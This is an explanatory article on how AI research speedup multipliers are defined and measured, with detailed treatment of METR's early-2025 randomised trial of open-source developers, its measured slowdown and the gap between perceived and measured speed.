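# Measured AI research speedups as evidence that AI is accelerating its own development

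## What a research speedup multiplier measures

A research speedup multiplier is how many times faster research goes with artificial intelligence (AI) than without it. At 1x, AI makes no difference; at 2x, research moves twice as fast; below 1x, AI slows the work down. Researchers use the number at very different scales, from one programmer's afternoon to a company's yearly output. It matters most in AI research, because AI companies now use their own systems to write code, run experiments and analyse results when developing the next ones. If that help is large, AI may be accelerating its own development, and a multiplier looks like a way to find out at a single date, without waiting for years of data.

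### The definition

Suppose that AI as a field would gain 10 points this year on some agreed scale if nobody in it used AI tools, and that with those tools it gains 15. Then

progress multiplier = progress per year with AI ÷ progress per year without AI = 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5x.

A progress multiplier measures how fast AI capabilities improve relative to the ordinary rate. With a multiplier of 1.5, the field makes eighteen months of ordinary progress in twelve. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* assigns an "AI R&D progress multiplier" to each milestone on a projected path to superintelligence.

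The same ratio for the tasks of one person or one team is a worker speedup, and it is usually calculated from hours rather than points. If a task takes eight hours with AI and ten without, the time ratio (time with AI divided by time without) is 0.8 and the speedup is its inverse, 1.25x. A 20% saving in time is therefore a 1.25x speedup, a 50% saving is 2x and a 90% saving is 10x. When the saving is large, a small error in the hours causes a large error in the multiplier. For example, a time ratio of 0.10 gives a 10x speedup, while 0.05 gives 20x.

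Only the 15 in the example can be observed. The 10 is a counterfactual, the progress that the same people would have made in the same year with the same computing power and no AI, and most of the difficulty in producing or judging a multiplier lies in estimating it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* frames the comparison as a choice between two situations, using a claim by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, about one of its systems. On the most direct reading, a 4x gain means that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI systems and having all its technical employees magically work four hours for every one, just as productively and without burnout. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes a 10x uplift in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) as a researcher living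 through ten days for each day that passes outside. She distinguishes this from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people do not get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one.

A progress multiplier also depends on the scale used to measure progress. The usual scale is a capability index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines capability in its calibration as the exponential of the ECI score, so a steady gain in points each year already means steady exponential growth in capability. A METR forecasting study (2025) instead used "effective compute", which measures how much more computing power a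 team would have needed to match a new model with the old algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. The study described fast progress as a typical year's progress from 2018 to 2024 happening every four months, which is a multiplier of 3x. The two scales give the same multiplier only to the extent that the index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues think the relationship has looked close to that for training compute, over many orders of magnitude.

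### How it differs from fitting a trend

The more familiar way to look for acceleration is to plot each model's index score against its release date, fit a line, and check whether recent models sit above it. Each model adds only one point, and the points scatter, so a bend becomes visible only after several models have landed on the new slope, many months after the change. Epoch AI, the research group behind the ECI, fitted a range of curves to four capability metrics with data from 2023 onward. For any one metric, several upward-bending curves fitted well, and Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The method also works on other series. In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush searched public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for a change of pace that language models might have caused.

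A trend also doesn't show what caused it. If a developer gained 10 points in 2024 and 15 in 2026, its later pace was 1.5 times the earlier one, but the progress multiplier depends on what it would have gained in 2026 without AI. If the company had hired more people and bought more chips, it might have gained 12 points without AI, making the multiplier 15 ÷ 12, or 1.25x. If the easy ideas had run out, it might have gained only 7.5 points, making the multiplier 2x. The scores are the same in both cases. Even a developer whose pace never changed could have a multiplier of 2x, if its gain would have fallen from 10 points to 5 without AI, and fitting a curve to its scores wouldn't reveal this.

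In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR therefore set out to learn both whether the growth rate of Anthropic's internal capabilities had risen and how much of any rise was due to AI, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported.

A multiplier relies on a comparison with work done without AI instead of on the history. In principle, one well-run study can produce it in a month, even for a tool released a few weeks earlier. But researchers have to either watch people work without AI or estimate how they would have done without it, and this is getting harder. METR (2026), in a note on the records that coding agents leave behind, observes that such studies cost more as working without AI becomes more of a sacrifice. A multiplier also applies only to the date of the study and doesn't show whether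 the speedup is rising or falling.

### Claims that a multiplier can and cannot carry

Writers on AI progress often conflate three claims that each need their own evidence: that workers are faster, that AI progress is faster, and that each gain makes the next one come faster.

To show that AI makes workers faster, a study has to compare the same kind of work with and without AI, and that work has to be the work that matters. Companies can count code, but eight times as much code is not eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job (Kwa 2026). Kwa uses "researcher uplift" for the factor by which a researcher's total effective output rises. Estimating it from the amount of code requires assumptions about the quality of the code and the economics of the rest of the job. A study also has to choose which of several kinds of worker speedup to measure.

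The pace of AI progress depends on more than how fast researchers work. They also have to test their ideas, and faster programming does not supply the computing power for those tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists other constraints, including ambiguous goals and the long wait to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model. A team could therefore write its code in a third of the time and still release its next model only a little sooner. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that reducing effort at one stage may not shorten the full development cycle, so the effect on overall progress has to be measured and cannot be inferred from task speed alone. That is perhaps too strict, because a worker speedup combined with a good model of how the other inputs affect progress does provide some evidence about overall progress. But that model is then part of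 the evidence and has to be evaluated too.

Self-acceleration is the claim that each gain makes the next one come faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the mechanism as a loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at research act as an enlarged research workforce, and that workforce produces still better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Evidence for self-acceleration has to concern change over time. The invented figures below show why, with index points gained each year and the multiplier in brackets.

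| Year | Without AI | Steady multiplier | Rising multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 (1.5x) | 15 (1.5x) |
| 2 | 10 | 15 (1.5x) | 20 (2x) |
| 3 | 10 | 15 (1.5x) | 30 (3x) |

In the steady case, AI speeds up progress once and the gain lasts, while in the rising case AI keeps speeding it up further. A perfect study in year 1 would measure a 1.5x speedup in both cases.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement with a "reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback from each AI system into the next with the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effects of small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. In this model, a system can pass 1 before anyone sees acceleration, and progress can be very rapid while the number stays below 1. Cunningham and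 colleagues reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases in which the growth rate would keep rising even with human labour and computing power held fixed, a much stronger condition than a multiplier above 1x.

A speedup multiplier measures how much sooner research gets done, which is different from how much of the work is automated. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes metrics for tracking the extent of automation. Cunningham and colleagues object to treating full automation of AI research as sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than the automated researchers improve. METR (2026), in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, criticized the company's argument for missing the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

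### Trials, surveys and timed agent tasks

Researchers have three main ways to obtain a multiplier or something close to one, and they observe different things.

In a controlled trial, the organisers list tasks and randomly decide for each one whether the worker may use AI. Over many tasks, the two groups come out about equally hard, so a difference in their average times suggests an effect of AI. Some trials randomly assign people instead of tasks. Either way, the organisers observe hours of work both with and without AI, which neither of the other methods does. However, they observe only particular people, tools and tasks, so applying the result to a whole laboratory requires a further inference.

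A trial covers a limited number of tasks, so chance affects its estimate, and careful researchers report a confidence interval with it. Suppose a trial finds a speedup of 1.5x with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9x to 2.4x. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. This interval contains both 1x and 2x, so the data are compatible with no effect and also with a doubling. The interval accounts only for chance. If workers had kept the tasks they most wanted to do with AI out of the trial, the estimate would be biased, and the interval would not reflect that bias.

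A survey asks people to estimate the effect of AI on their work instead of measuring it through random assignment. METR (2026), in a survey on AI use, asked people how much AI changed the value of their work in March 2026, then asked the same question about a year earlier and a year ahead. The answers reflect what people believe, since respondents know how their work goes with AI but have to imagine how it would go without it. The difference between the speedup they report and the speedup a trial measures is called the perception gap. Surveys are cheap and quick, and they can cover whole jobs, including the parts that would be hard to study in a trial.

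In timed agent tasks, testers give an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps on its own, a piece of research engineering that human experts have also attempted. They then compare its time or score with the experts', which is called the human baseline. Cunningham and colleagues describe tests in recent system cards (the documents that developers publish about new models) in which the humans had between 8 and 40 hours per problem. These tests measure what the agent can do alone on a well-specified problem, but not how much time it saves a researcher. If an agent takes ten minutes to finish a task that takes an expert eight hours, the ratio is 48. But if a researcher spends two hours setting up the task and checking the result, the speedup on that task is closer to 4x.

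METR's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes with a 50% success rate, needs the same kind of conversion. In a note on the metric's limitations, METR (2026) explains that converting a horizon into a research speedup would require measuring how long a person spends prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. Those measurements would need a much richer source of data, such as screen recordings.

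Some methods combine measurement with estimation. The METR note on coding agents drew on 5,305 transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff. The time staff spent with AI came from the transcripts, while a language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without it.

### A pause triggered by a measurement

Much of the interest in speedup multipliers comes from the hope that a developer or government could commit in advance to stop training or releasing stronger models once the multiplier reaches a set threshold. A multiplier might give earlier warning than a trend in AI progress, which may not visibly change until the models that worry people already exist. The measurement has to be accurate, because an error could stop work before the true speedup reaches the threshold or let work continue after it does.

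Developers already write thresholds of this general kind, though crossing one need not mean a pause. Anthropic's current policy, as Cotra summarises it, defines dramatic acceleration by two conditions. First, the company must observe or expect overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the cause must plausibly be the automation of that research, not growth in computing power or other inputs. The first condition can be tested by fitting trends, but the second requires a comparison with a world without AI, which a multiplier is meant to supply.

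## Choosing which speedup to measure

A pause threshold of 2x is useful only if the people applying it agree on what has doubled. Published results are often given as changes in time, changes in output, or shares of work done by AI. These are easy to convert to multipliers, but two correct multipliers for the same worker can differ because they may cover different sets of tasks.

### Converting reported results

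Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found that developers took 19% longer on tasks for which they could use AI. These tasks took 1.19 times as long, so the speedup is 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84x. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that they use "speedup" and "slowdown" loosely, since the words refer to rates and the 19% is a change in time.

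The same convention can make a speedup look like a slowdown. In an update on its second trial, METR (2026) gave a "speedup of -18%" for the developers who had also taken part in the first. METR meant 18% less time, which is a time ratio of 0.82 and a speedup of 1.22x. The confidence interval, from -38% to +9%, becomes 0.92x to 1.61x. Its ends swap places because the longest time gives the smallest speedup.

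Percentages of "uplift" normally describe output per hour, so they are added to 1. A 100% uplift is 2x.

| Reported result | Time ratio | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 19% longer | 1.19 | 0.84x |
| 18% shorter | 0.82 | 1.22x |
| 50% shorter | 0.50 | 2x |
| 50% uplift | 0.67 | 1.5x |
| 100% uplift | 0.50 | 2x |

The average speedup also depends on how it is calculated. Suppose AI halves the time for one task and doubles it for another that used to take equally long. Averaging the two speedups (2x and 0.5x) gives 1.25x, an apparent gain. Averaging the two time ratios (0.5 and 2) also gives 1.25, but this is a speedup of 0.8x, a loss. Becker and colleagues analysed the logarithm of time, which treats a halving and a doubling as equal and opposite, so these two tasks would average out to 1x. The 0.8x figure is the right one for the change in the worker's total hours.

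### Old tasks and new tasks

Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours on 10 analyses and 10 write-ups, at 2 hours each. AI then cuts the time for an analysis to half an hour but doesn't change the time for a write-up. The original tasks now take 25 hours, 5 for the analyses and 20 for the write-ups, so the speedup is 40 ÷ 25, or 1.6x.

She still has 40 hours, and analyses now take less time. If she does 40 analyses and 10 write-ups, she fills her 40 hours with work that would have taken 100 hours without AI. The speedup on this new set of tasks is 2.5x.

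METR (2026), in a note on how people switch tasks when AI changes their cost, argues that the gain in the value of her work should lie between 1.6x and 2.5x. With AI, she could have kept her old mix and done 1.6 times as much of everything, which is 16 analyses and 16 write-ups. She chose 40 and 10 instead, so the new mix must be worth at least as much, and the value gain is at least 1.6x. Without AI, she could have done 40% of her new mix, which is 16 analyses and 4 write-ups. She chose 10 and 10, so the old mix must be worth at least as much as 40% of the new one, and the value gain is at most 2.5x. Economists use the same argument, with money in place of hours, to work out how much a shopper gains when prices fall and she changes what she buys.

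A single figure requires an assumption about how the two kinds of work combine. In METR's illustration, value is the square root of the product of the two quantities. By that formula, the researcher's old week was worth √(10 × 10) = 10 and her new week is worth √(40 × 10) = 20, a value gain of 2x. Spending equal hours on the two kinds of work, as she does, maximises value under this formula.

The bounds move apart as AI gets better at one kind of work. In METR's own example, an engineer writes documents and pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). When AI doubles the speed of pull requests, the bounds are 1.33x and 1.5x. In a second example, where pull requests are five times as fast, the bounds are 1.67x and 3x, and the value gain is 2.24x.

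Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the ordering for a worker who divides her time to maximise value, and for whom doubling every kind of output doubles the value. Either condition can fail. If returns diminish, so that twice the output is worth only 1.41 times as much, the researcher's new week is worth 1.41 times the old one, which is below the lower bound of 1.6x. Matching the new week without AI would still take her 80 hours, twice her usual week, so the value gain is still 2x when measured in hours. Measuring in hours is therefore safer when value has no natural unit.

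The other condition fails when people misjudge how much AI helps or use it because they enjoy it. Suppose she overdoes the analyses, completing 72 of them and only 2 write-ups, which also takes 40 hours. The speedup on that set is 3.7x, but by the square-root formula the value gain is only 1.2x, less than the 1.6x she would have gotten by keeping her old mix.

Estimates built from shares of time run into the same problem, because "four times faster on half the job" can mean two different total speedups. METR's note on coding-agent transcripts gives the example of a researcher who spends 4 hours coding with AI at 4x and 4 hours in meetings, for a total of 2.5x. In that example, coding fills half the working day with AI. If coding had filled half the day before AI, the old day's work would now take 5 hours instead of 8, and the total would be 1.6x.

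Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives a formula for the value gain that uses the share from before AI:

value gain = ((1 − s) + s × g^(e − 1))^(1 ÷ (e − 1))

Here s is the share of time that went to the tasks AI now speeds up, g is the speedup on those tasks, and e is the elasticity of substitution, or how readily one kind of work can replace another. For the researcher, s is 0.5 and g is 4. If every write-up needs exactly one analysis, e is 0 and the gain is 1.6x. As e approaches 1, the gain approaches 2x, and if analyses could replace write-ups entirely, it would be 4x. Cunningham points out that e can be inferred from the time shares before and after AI. An unchanged share, like the 20 hours the researcher spends on analyses in both weeks, implies an e of 1. Companies that want to measure a value gain therefore need a record of how their staff divided their time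 before the tools arrived, which is hard to reconstruct later.

### Speed gain and value gain

The speed gain is how much faster people complete the tasks they now do, and the value gain is how much more useful work they deliver. The researcher's speed gain is 2.5x and her value gain is 2x. METR asked about both in its 2026 survey of technical workers because it suspected that people asked about productivity tend to think of speed. One question about value was how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median speed gain was 3x, while the three median value gains ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

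METR expects speed to overstate value mainly because people take on work that AI does quickly but that was never a priority. Suppose an academic spends 4 hours, a tenth of the working week, building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the speed gain for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x, though the research may have barely progressed. Speed can also understate value, because it does not capture how AI makes more valuable tasks possible.

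METR's researchers call work that people do only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". As an example, Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them started building apps for his own use once a model could produce a working one in a single attempt. Earlier tools had already reduced the effort, but not enough for him to start. He had built almost none before, which Cunningham and Whitfill argue is evidence that the apps were worth little relative to the effort they used to take.

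Such work still has some value. Kwa puts a lower bound on that value by noting that most of his colleagues get less than a 25x speedup on barely useful code. Someone who spends an hour using AI to write code that would have taken 25 hours by hand presumably thinks the result is worth at least as much as the core code she could have written in that hour. Each of those 25 hours of work is then worth at least 4% of an hour of core code. This, too, assumes that she spends her time sensibly.

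Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done without AI, can make up a large part of a measured speedup. In its transcript study, METR estimated time savings of about 1.5x to 13x on work that seven staff members did with a coding agent, and it treats those figures as a soft upper bound on their productivity gains. One staff member went through eight pull requests and found that they would not have done 3.5 of them without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the time that all eight would have taken by hand.

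Mixing the two task sets can produce a number that is neither an upper nor a lower bound. METR's note on task switching examines an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude in 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it sped up the requests they brought to it by 5x, then combined the two as 0.11 × ln 5. The 11% comes from a catalogue of pre-AI occupations, while the 5x comes from requests that people made because they had Claude. A translator who finishes a paragraph five times faster does not necessarily translate whole legal documents five times faster. METR concludes that the estimate is probably too high, even though weights from the old tasks would normally make it too low.

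A controlled trial does not by itself settle which set of tasks is measured. METR thinks its trials plausibly used tasks from somewhere between the old mix and the new one, because developers chose them without knowing whether they would be allowed to use AI.

### Faster staff, more staff and shares of work

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research measures a whole company's speedup by "serial labor acceleration", the factor by which staff without AI would have to work faster for the company to be equally well off, as in the four-hours-for-every-one comparison. This is a value gain for the whole company, counted in working time, because the imagined staff choose their own tasks. Greenblatt distinguishes it from "current work acceleration", how much slower the company would have been if it had done last week's work without AI. Current work acceleration is the speedup on new tasks, and Cadillac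 tasks inflate it.

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* gives his earlier version of the definition, which specifies the conditions in more detail. It assumes that the company has had a reasonable time (perhaps six months) to adapt to the AI and may spend as much on running AI as on salaries, and it uses the public AI systems of January 2023 as the baseline. Each of these choices can change the number, so anyone who publishes a figure ought to state them.

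The definition covers only labor, not computing power, and it leaves out some of what AI does for AI companies. One reader objected that companies use AI to generate training data and grade model outputs, which human staff could not do even if they worked twice as fast. Greenblatt replied that he meant work that employees do or typically would do. A commenter then described a model that helps staff only modestly but mass-produces training environments so well that it causes very rapid progress. Measuring serial labor acceleration would give little warning of such a model.

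"Parallel labor acceleration" measures AI's benefit in extra staff instead of faster staff. It is the factor by which the company would have to multiply its staff to be as well off without AI as it is with it, assuming the new people are as skilled and well informed as the current ones. Like Cotra with her team of ten, Greenblatt considers a given parallel speedup much less valuable than an equal serial one. Extra people have to divide the work and coordinate, and they cannot shorten a chain of steps that each depend on the last. If it takes three people without AI to match one person working at double speed, the same AI gives 2x on the serial measure and 3x on the parallel one.

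The share of work done by AI is easier to collect but much harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code merged into the company's codebase at more than 80% as of May 2026. An 80% share does not imply that people are five times as productive. In the worked example, AI speeds up 40 of the researcher's 50 finished pieces, which is also 80%, and her value gain is 2x. Greenblatt argues in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the share overstates the benefit because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code. The share also depends on whether one counts scripts that someone runs once and throws away.

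Counts of output also have to be converted. The researcher produced four times as many analyses, but the value of her work only doubled. Kwa applies the same square-root rule to Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that coding took half of their time before AI and that nothing else got faster, he gets √8, or about 2.8x. The result barely changes if code and other work are somewhat easier or harder to substitute for each other, but it does depend on a line of code being worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task, an estimate that Kwa himself calls sketchy. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4x and the formula gives about 2.1x.

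Of these measures, serial labor acceleration comes closest to measuring research progress. It counts useful work instead of activity, covers the whole company and does not rely on the assumption that adding people increases output proportionally. In practice, researchers have to estimate it from the other measures.

| Measure | Question it answers | In the worked example | Relation to research progress |
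|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup on old tasks | How much faster would the work people did before AI get done now? | 1.6x | Tends to be too low, because it ignores the benefit of switching tasks |
| Speed gain (new tasks) | How much longer would today's work take without AI? | 2.5x | Tends to be too high, because it counts Cadillac tasks at their full cost in time |
| Share of work done by AI | How much of the output comes from AI? | 80% | Weak, with no fixed conversion to a speedup |
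| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times more staff without AI would be equally useful? | 2x or more | Overstates the gain unless converted to the serial measure |
| Value gain | How much more useful work does a person deliver? | 2x | Close for one person, but misses bottlenecks between people |
| Serial labor acceleration | How many times faster would staff without AI have to work? | 2x | Closest, but still needs a model of how labour and computing power combine |

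## Running a controlled trial

METR's early-2025 trial is a good one to copy because Becker and colleagues published nearly every step, including the instructions they gave participants. METR ran it to help track whether AI tools are accelerating AI research, but the participants were maintainers of open-source software, so applying the result to AI researchers requires further argument.

Earlier trials often gave everyone the same exercise. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. Programmers had to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages, as quickly as possible. Becker and colleagues list the result as a 56% speedup. Giving everyone the same exercise makes the comparison simple, but writing an HTTP server is unlike most software work, and the model had probably seen many similar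 programs in training. Other researchers have studied people in their normal jobs and reported gains of 14% to 51% in counts of output, such as lines of code or pull requests. Those counts can rise without more work getting done, for example when people split one change into several. METR also used real work, but fixed the list of tasks before anyone knew which of them would allow AI.

### Finding people and listing tasks

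METR looked for developers through its own contacts, online forums and popular GitHub projects. Of the 51 who filled in a form, it kept about 20 who had contributed heavily to their project and had time to take part. The final results cover 16. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code on average. METR wanted experts because earlier studies had mostly found larger gains for less experienced workers, and there was less research on highly skilled ones.

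METR paid the developers $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each finished task because that would have encouraged them to split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards. Hourly pay gives developers no reason to hurry, whether or not they use AI.

Each developer then listed at least ten tasks they already wanted to do on their project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. METR asked them to break any task longer than about two hours into parts. They briefly described each task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. In the later part of the study, they also rated how familiar the work was.

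Because the list came before participants learned which tasks would allow AI, nobody could pick easier tasks for one condition or plan a more ambitious version of a task knowing that AI would be available. Participants said the tasks were normal but on the short side, and the list left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs, which also take up a maintainer's time.

### Assigning and timing the work

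METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether developers could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Otherwise, they could not use generative AI but could still use search engines. The trial measured the effect of allowing AI, whether or not developers used it. When they did, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

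Randomising tasks instead of people is important in a small trial because some developers may work much faster than others. If METR had given AI to eight people and withheld it from the other eight, a few unusually fast people in one group could have looked like an effect of AI. With randomised tasks, every developer works both with and without AI, so each one is mostly compared with themselves. METR confirms in a later note that randomising people would make it harder to detect an effect. The weakness of randomising tasks is that developers can leave out tasks they would hate to do without AI, which became a serious problem in METR's second trial.

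Developers timed themselves, counting only active work, and separately reported the time they spent before and after another developer reviewed their change. Review helps the comparison because strict reviewers accept work of about the same quality whether or not AI helped write it. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on AI-allowed tasks and 9 minutes on the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

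METR checked the self-reported times against recordings of the developers' screens. For tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 24% using self-reported times and 25% using the length of the recordings. When the study ended, 27 tasks had not gone through review, so METR filled in the average review time. As an extreme test, it then added an hour of review to the unreviewed tasks in one condition and nothing in the other. The slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the extra hour.

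### Estimating the time ratio

Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with a regression, a formula fitted to all 246 tasks at once:

log T = a + b × AI + d × log F + error

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The fitted b is the average difference in log time between tasks where AI was allowed and equally hard tasks where it wasn't, and e^b is the time ratio. METR's time ratio of 1.19 corresponds to a b of about 0.17.

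The formula uses the forecast to measure difficulty. By chance, the AI-allowed tasks were slightly harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the other tasks. If METR had only compared average times, it would have reported that tasks took 34% longer with AI. The regression attributes part of that difference to the harder tasks and estimates that AI made tasks take 19% longer. This adjustment is fair only because developers made their forecasts before the coin flip. Difficulty ratings made after the work would reflect how much AI had helped or hindered.

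The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, which is a speedup of between 0.72x and 0.98x and barely excludes 1x. The interval implies a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of about 0.08 on the log scale, so the result is a little over two standard errors from no effect. METR also tried a method that accounts for chance in which developers took part as well as in the tasks, and it gave a somewhat wider interval. The evidence for a slowdown in this group is therefore decent but not overwhelming.

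### The perception gap

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. They read a detailed description of the study and could earn $50, or in some cases $100, for an accurate answer. The table compares their average forecasts with the developers' beliefs and the measured result.

| Source of the figure | Change in time with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64x |
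| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured result | 19% more | 0.84x |

After weeks of working with and without AI, the developers still overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5, an error called the perception gap.

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They were also right about where AI would help most. AI didn't slow them down on tasks for which they expected it to save a third of the time or more, and the slowdown was larger the less time they expected it to save. But they were wrong about how much AI helped overall.

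METR (2025) explains that it considered leading with the perception gap instead of the slowdown because it thought the evidence for the gap was stronger and the gap was more likely to appear in other settings. The evidence for the gap does look stronger, since the measured result is about five standard errors from the developers' own estimate of a 20% saving but only about two from no effect. METR still gave the slowdown prominence because it was a real measured effect and was in some tension with METR's time-horizon results.

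It is harder to judge from 16 people whether the gap appears elsewhere. The final estimate was also a crude measure of what developers believed, because they gave a single number for the whole study in a survey that accompanied an exit interview, and some interviews took place as late as six weeks after the last task.

Burckhardt, who works on a library of mathematical software with more than five million lines of code, was one of the developers who thought that AI had made them 20% to 30% faster. His explanation for the gap, in *Using AI in the development of stdlib*, is that watching an agent build a working tool in seconds is memorable, while the work of checking and correcting its output is spread over many small, forgettable moments.

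### Why the tasks took longer

Developers could choose not to use AI, so if they had known it was slowing them down, they would presumably have stopped, and the effect would have been close to zero. Becker and colleagues therefore count over-optimism as one of the causes of the slowdown, since people who believe a tool is saving them time will keep using it when it isn't.

They examined 21 possible explanations in all, and found evidence for 5, evidence against 6, and mixed or no evidence for the other 10. Apart from over-optimism, the supported explanations concern the match between the work and the tools:

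- The developers knew their projects very well. The slowdown was larger on tasks that they rated as familiar, and several said that AI was most useful when they were doing something new.
- The projects were large and complex. Developers reported that the AI sometimes made unrelated changes elsewhere in the code, which they then had to find and remove.
- The output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and more than half of them said that they often had to make major changes to its code.
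- Much of what a maintainer knows about a project isn't written down. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who puts changes in the wrong place.

Cursor saved Burckhardt from looking up the syntax of a tool he seldom uses, and it wrote one code-checking rule almost perfectly at the first attempt. But on another rule, it made no progress while he kept prompting it to fix a bug. He thinks he should have thrown the code away and either started again or written it himself.

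METR had people label 143 hours of the screen recordings, noting what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds, and analysed the 84 hours that passed its quality checks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They were also idle somewhat more. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took about 4%.

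These shares may not describe the tasks that AI slowed the most. Newman (2025) reports in *Not So Fast* that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the labelled recordings, partly because METR started with the shorter videos to save money.

The rejected explanations for the slowdown mostly concern how the trial was run. Developers rarely broke the rules, and 54 labelled recordings of tasks that didn't allow AI showed 3 cases of its use. They mostly used the best models of the time. They left 13 assigned tasks unfinished, split almost evenly between the two conditions, and the developers who finished all their tasks were slowed by 21%.

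Some unresolved explanations could change what the slowdown means. Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. That difference could be chance, or they could have been doing more thorough work or just writing wordier code. However, developers who said that AI had led them to do more on a task were slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what one would expect if extra work explained the slowdown. Developers may also reasonably accept slower work if it is easier. Some found working with AI less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended.

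Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single factor, because each such comparison uses only part of an already small sample. They identify plausible causes of the 19% slowdown but cannot determine how much of it each one accounts for.

### Criticisms and answers

The most common criticism of the trial is that 16 developers are too few, but its precision comes mainly from its 246 tasks. Burckhardt finds the result hard to dismiss as noise. He calculates that a result this far in the other direction would have been extremely unlikely if AI had really given the 40% speedup that the experts predicted. Given the standard error above, the experts' forecasts are more than eight standard errors from the measured result. The small number of developers is a bigger problem for applying the result to other people. About a quarter of the participants seemed to be faster with AI, and a different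 16 might have included more such developers. METR may also have missed the people who benefit most from AI, because it recruited volunteers who were willing to give it up on half of their tasks.

Critics also point out that the setting was unusually hard for AI, and the authors agree. They say the result is consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They explicitly do not claim that AI fails to speed up most developers, and they say their participants are neither a majority nor a plurality of the profession.

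Another concern is that the trial couldn't be blinded, so participants knew which tasks allowed AI and might have worked harder on the others to beat it. Newman argues that this effect would have faded as the novelty wore off, but the slowdown persisted. Participants might also have overused AI because they were in a study about it. Developers who said they used AI normally accounted for 70 of the 246 tasks, while the rest said they were experimenting with it or using it as much as possible. The normal users were still slowed down, but by less. Inexperience could also have contributed to the slowdown, since only 44% of participants had used Cursor before, but Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of practice.

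Burckhardt also objects to how the study made people work. Because developers recorded their screens and timed one task at a time, he watched the agent instead of doing something else while it ran. He has since switched to giving an agent a whole task and reviewing the result later. METR's instructions allowed developers to work on several tasks at once, but timing each task by the developer's active hours is poorly suited to this newer way of working. In METR's second trial, some developers who worked on other things while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

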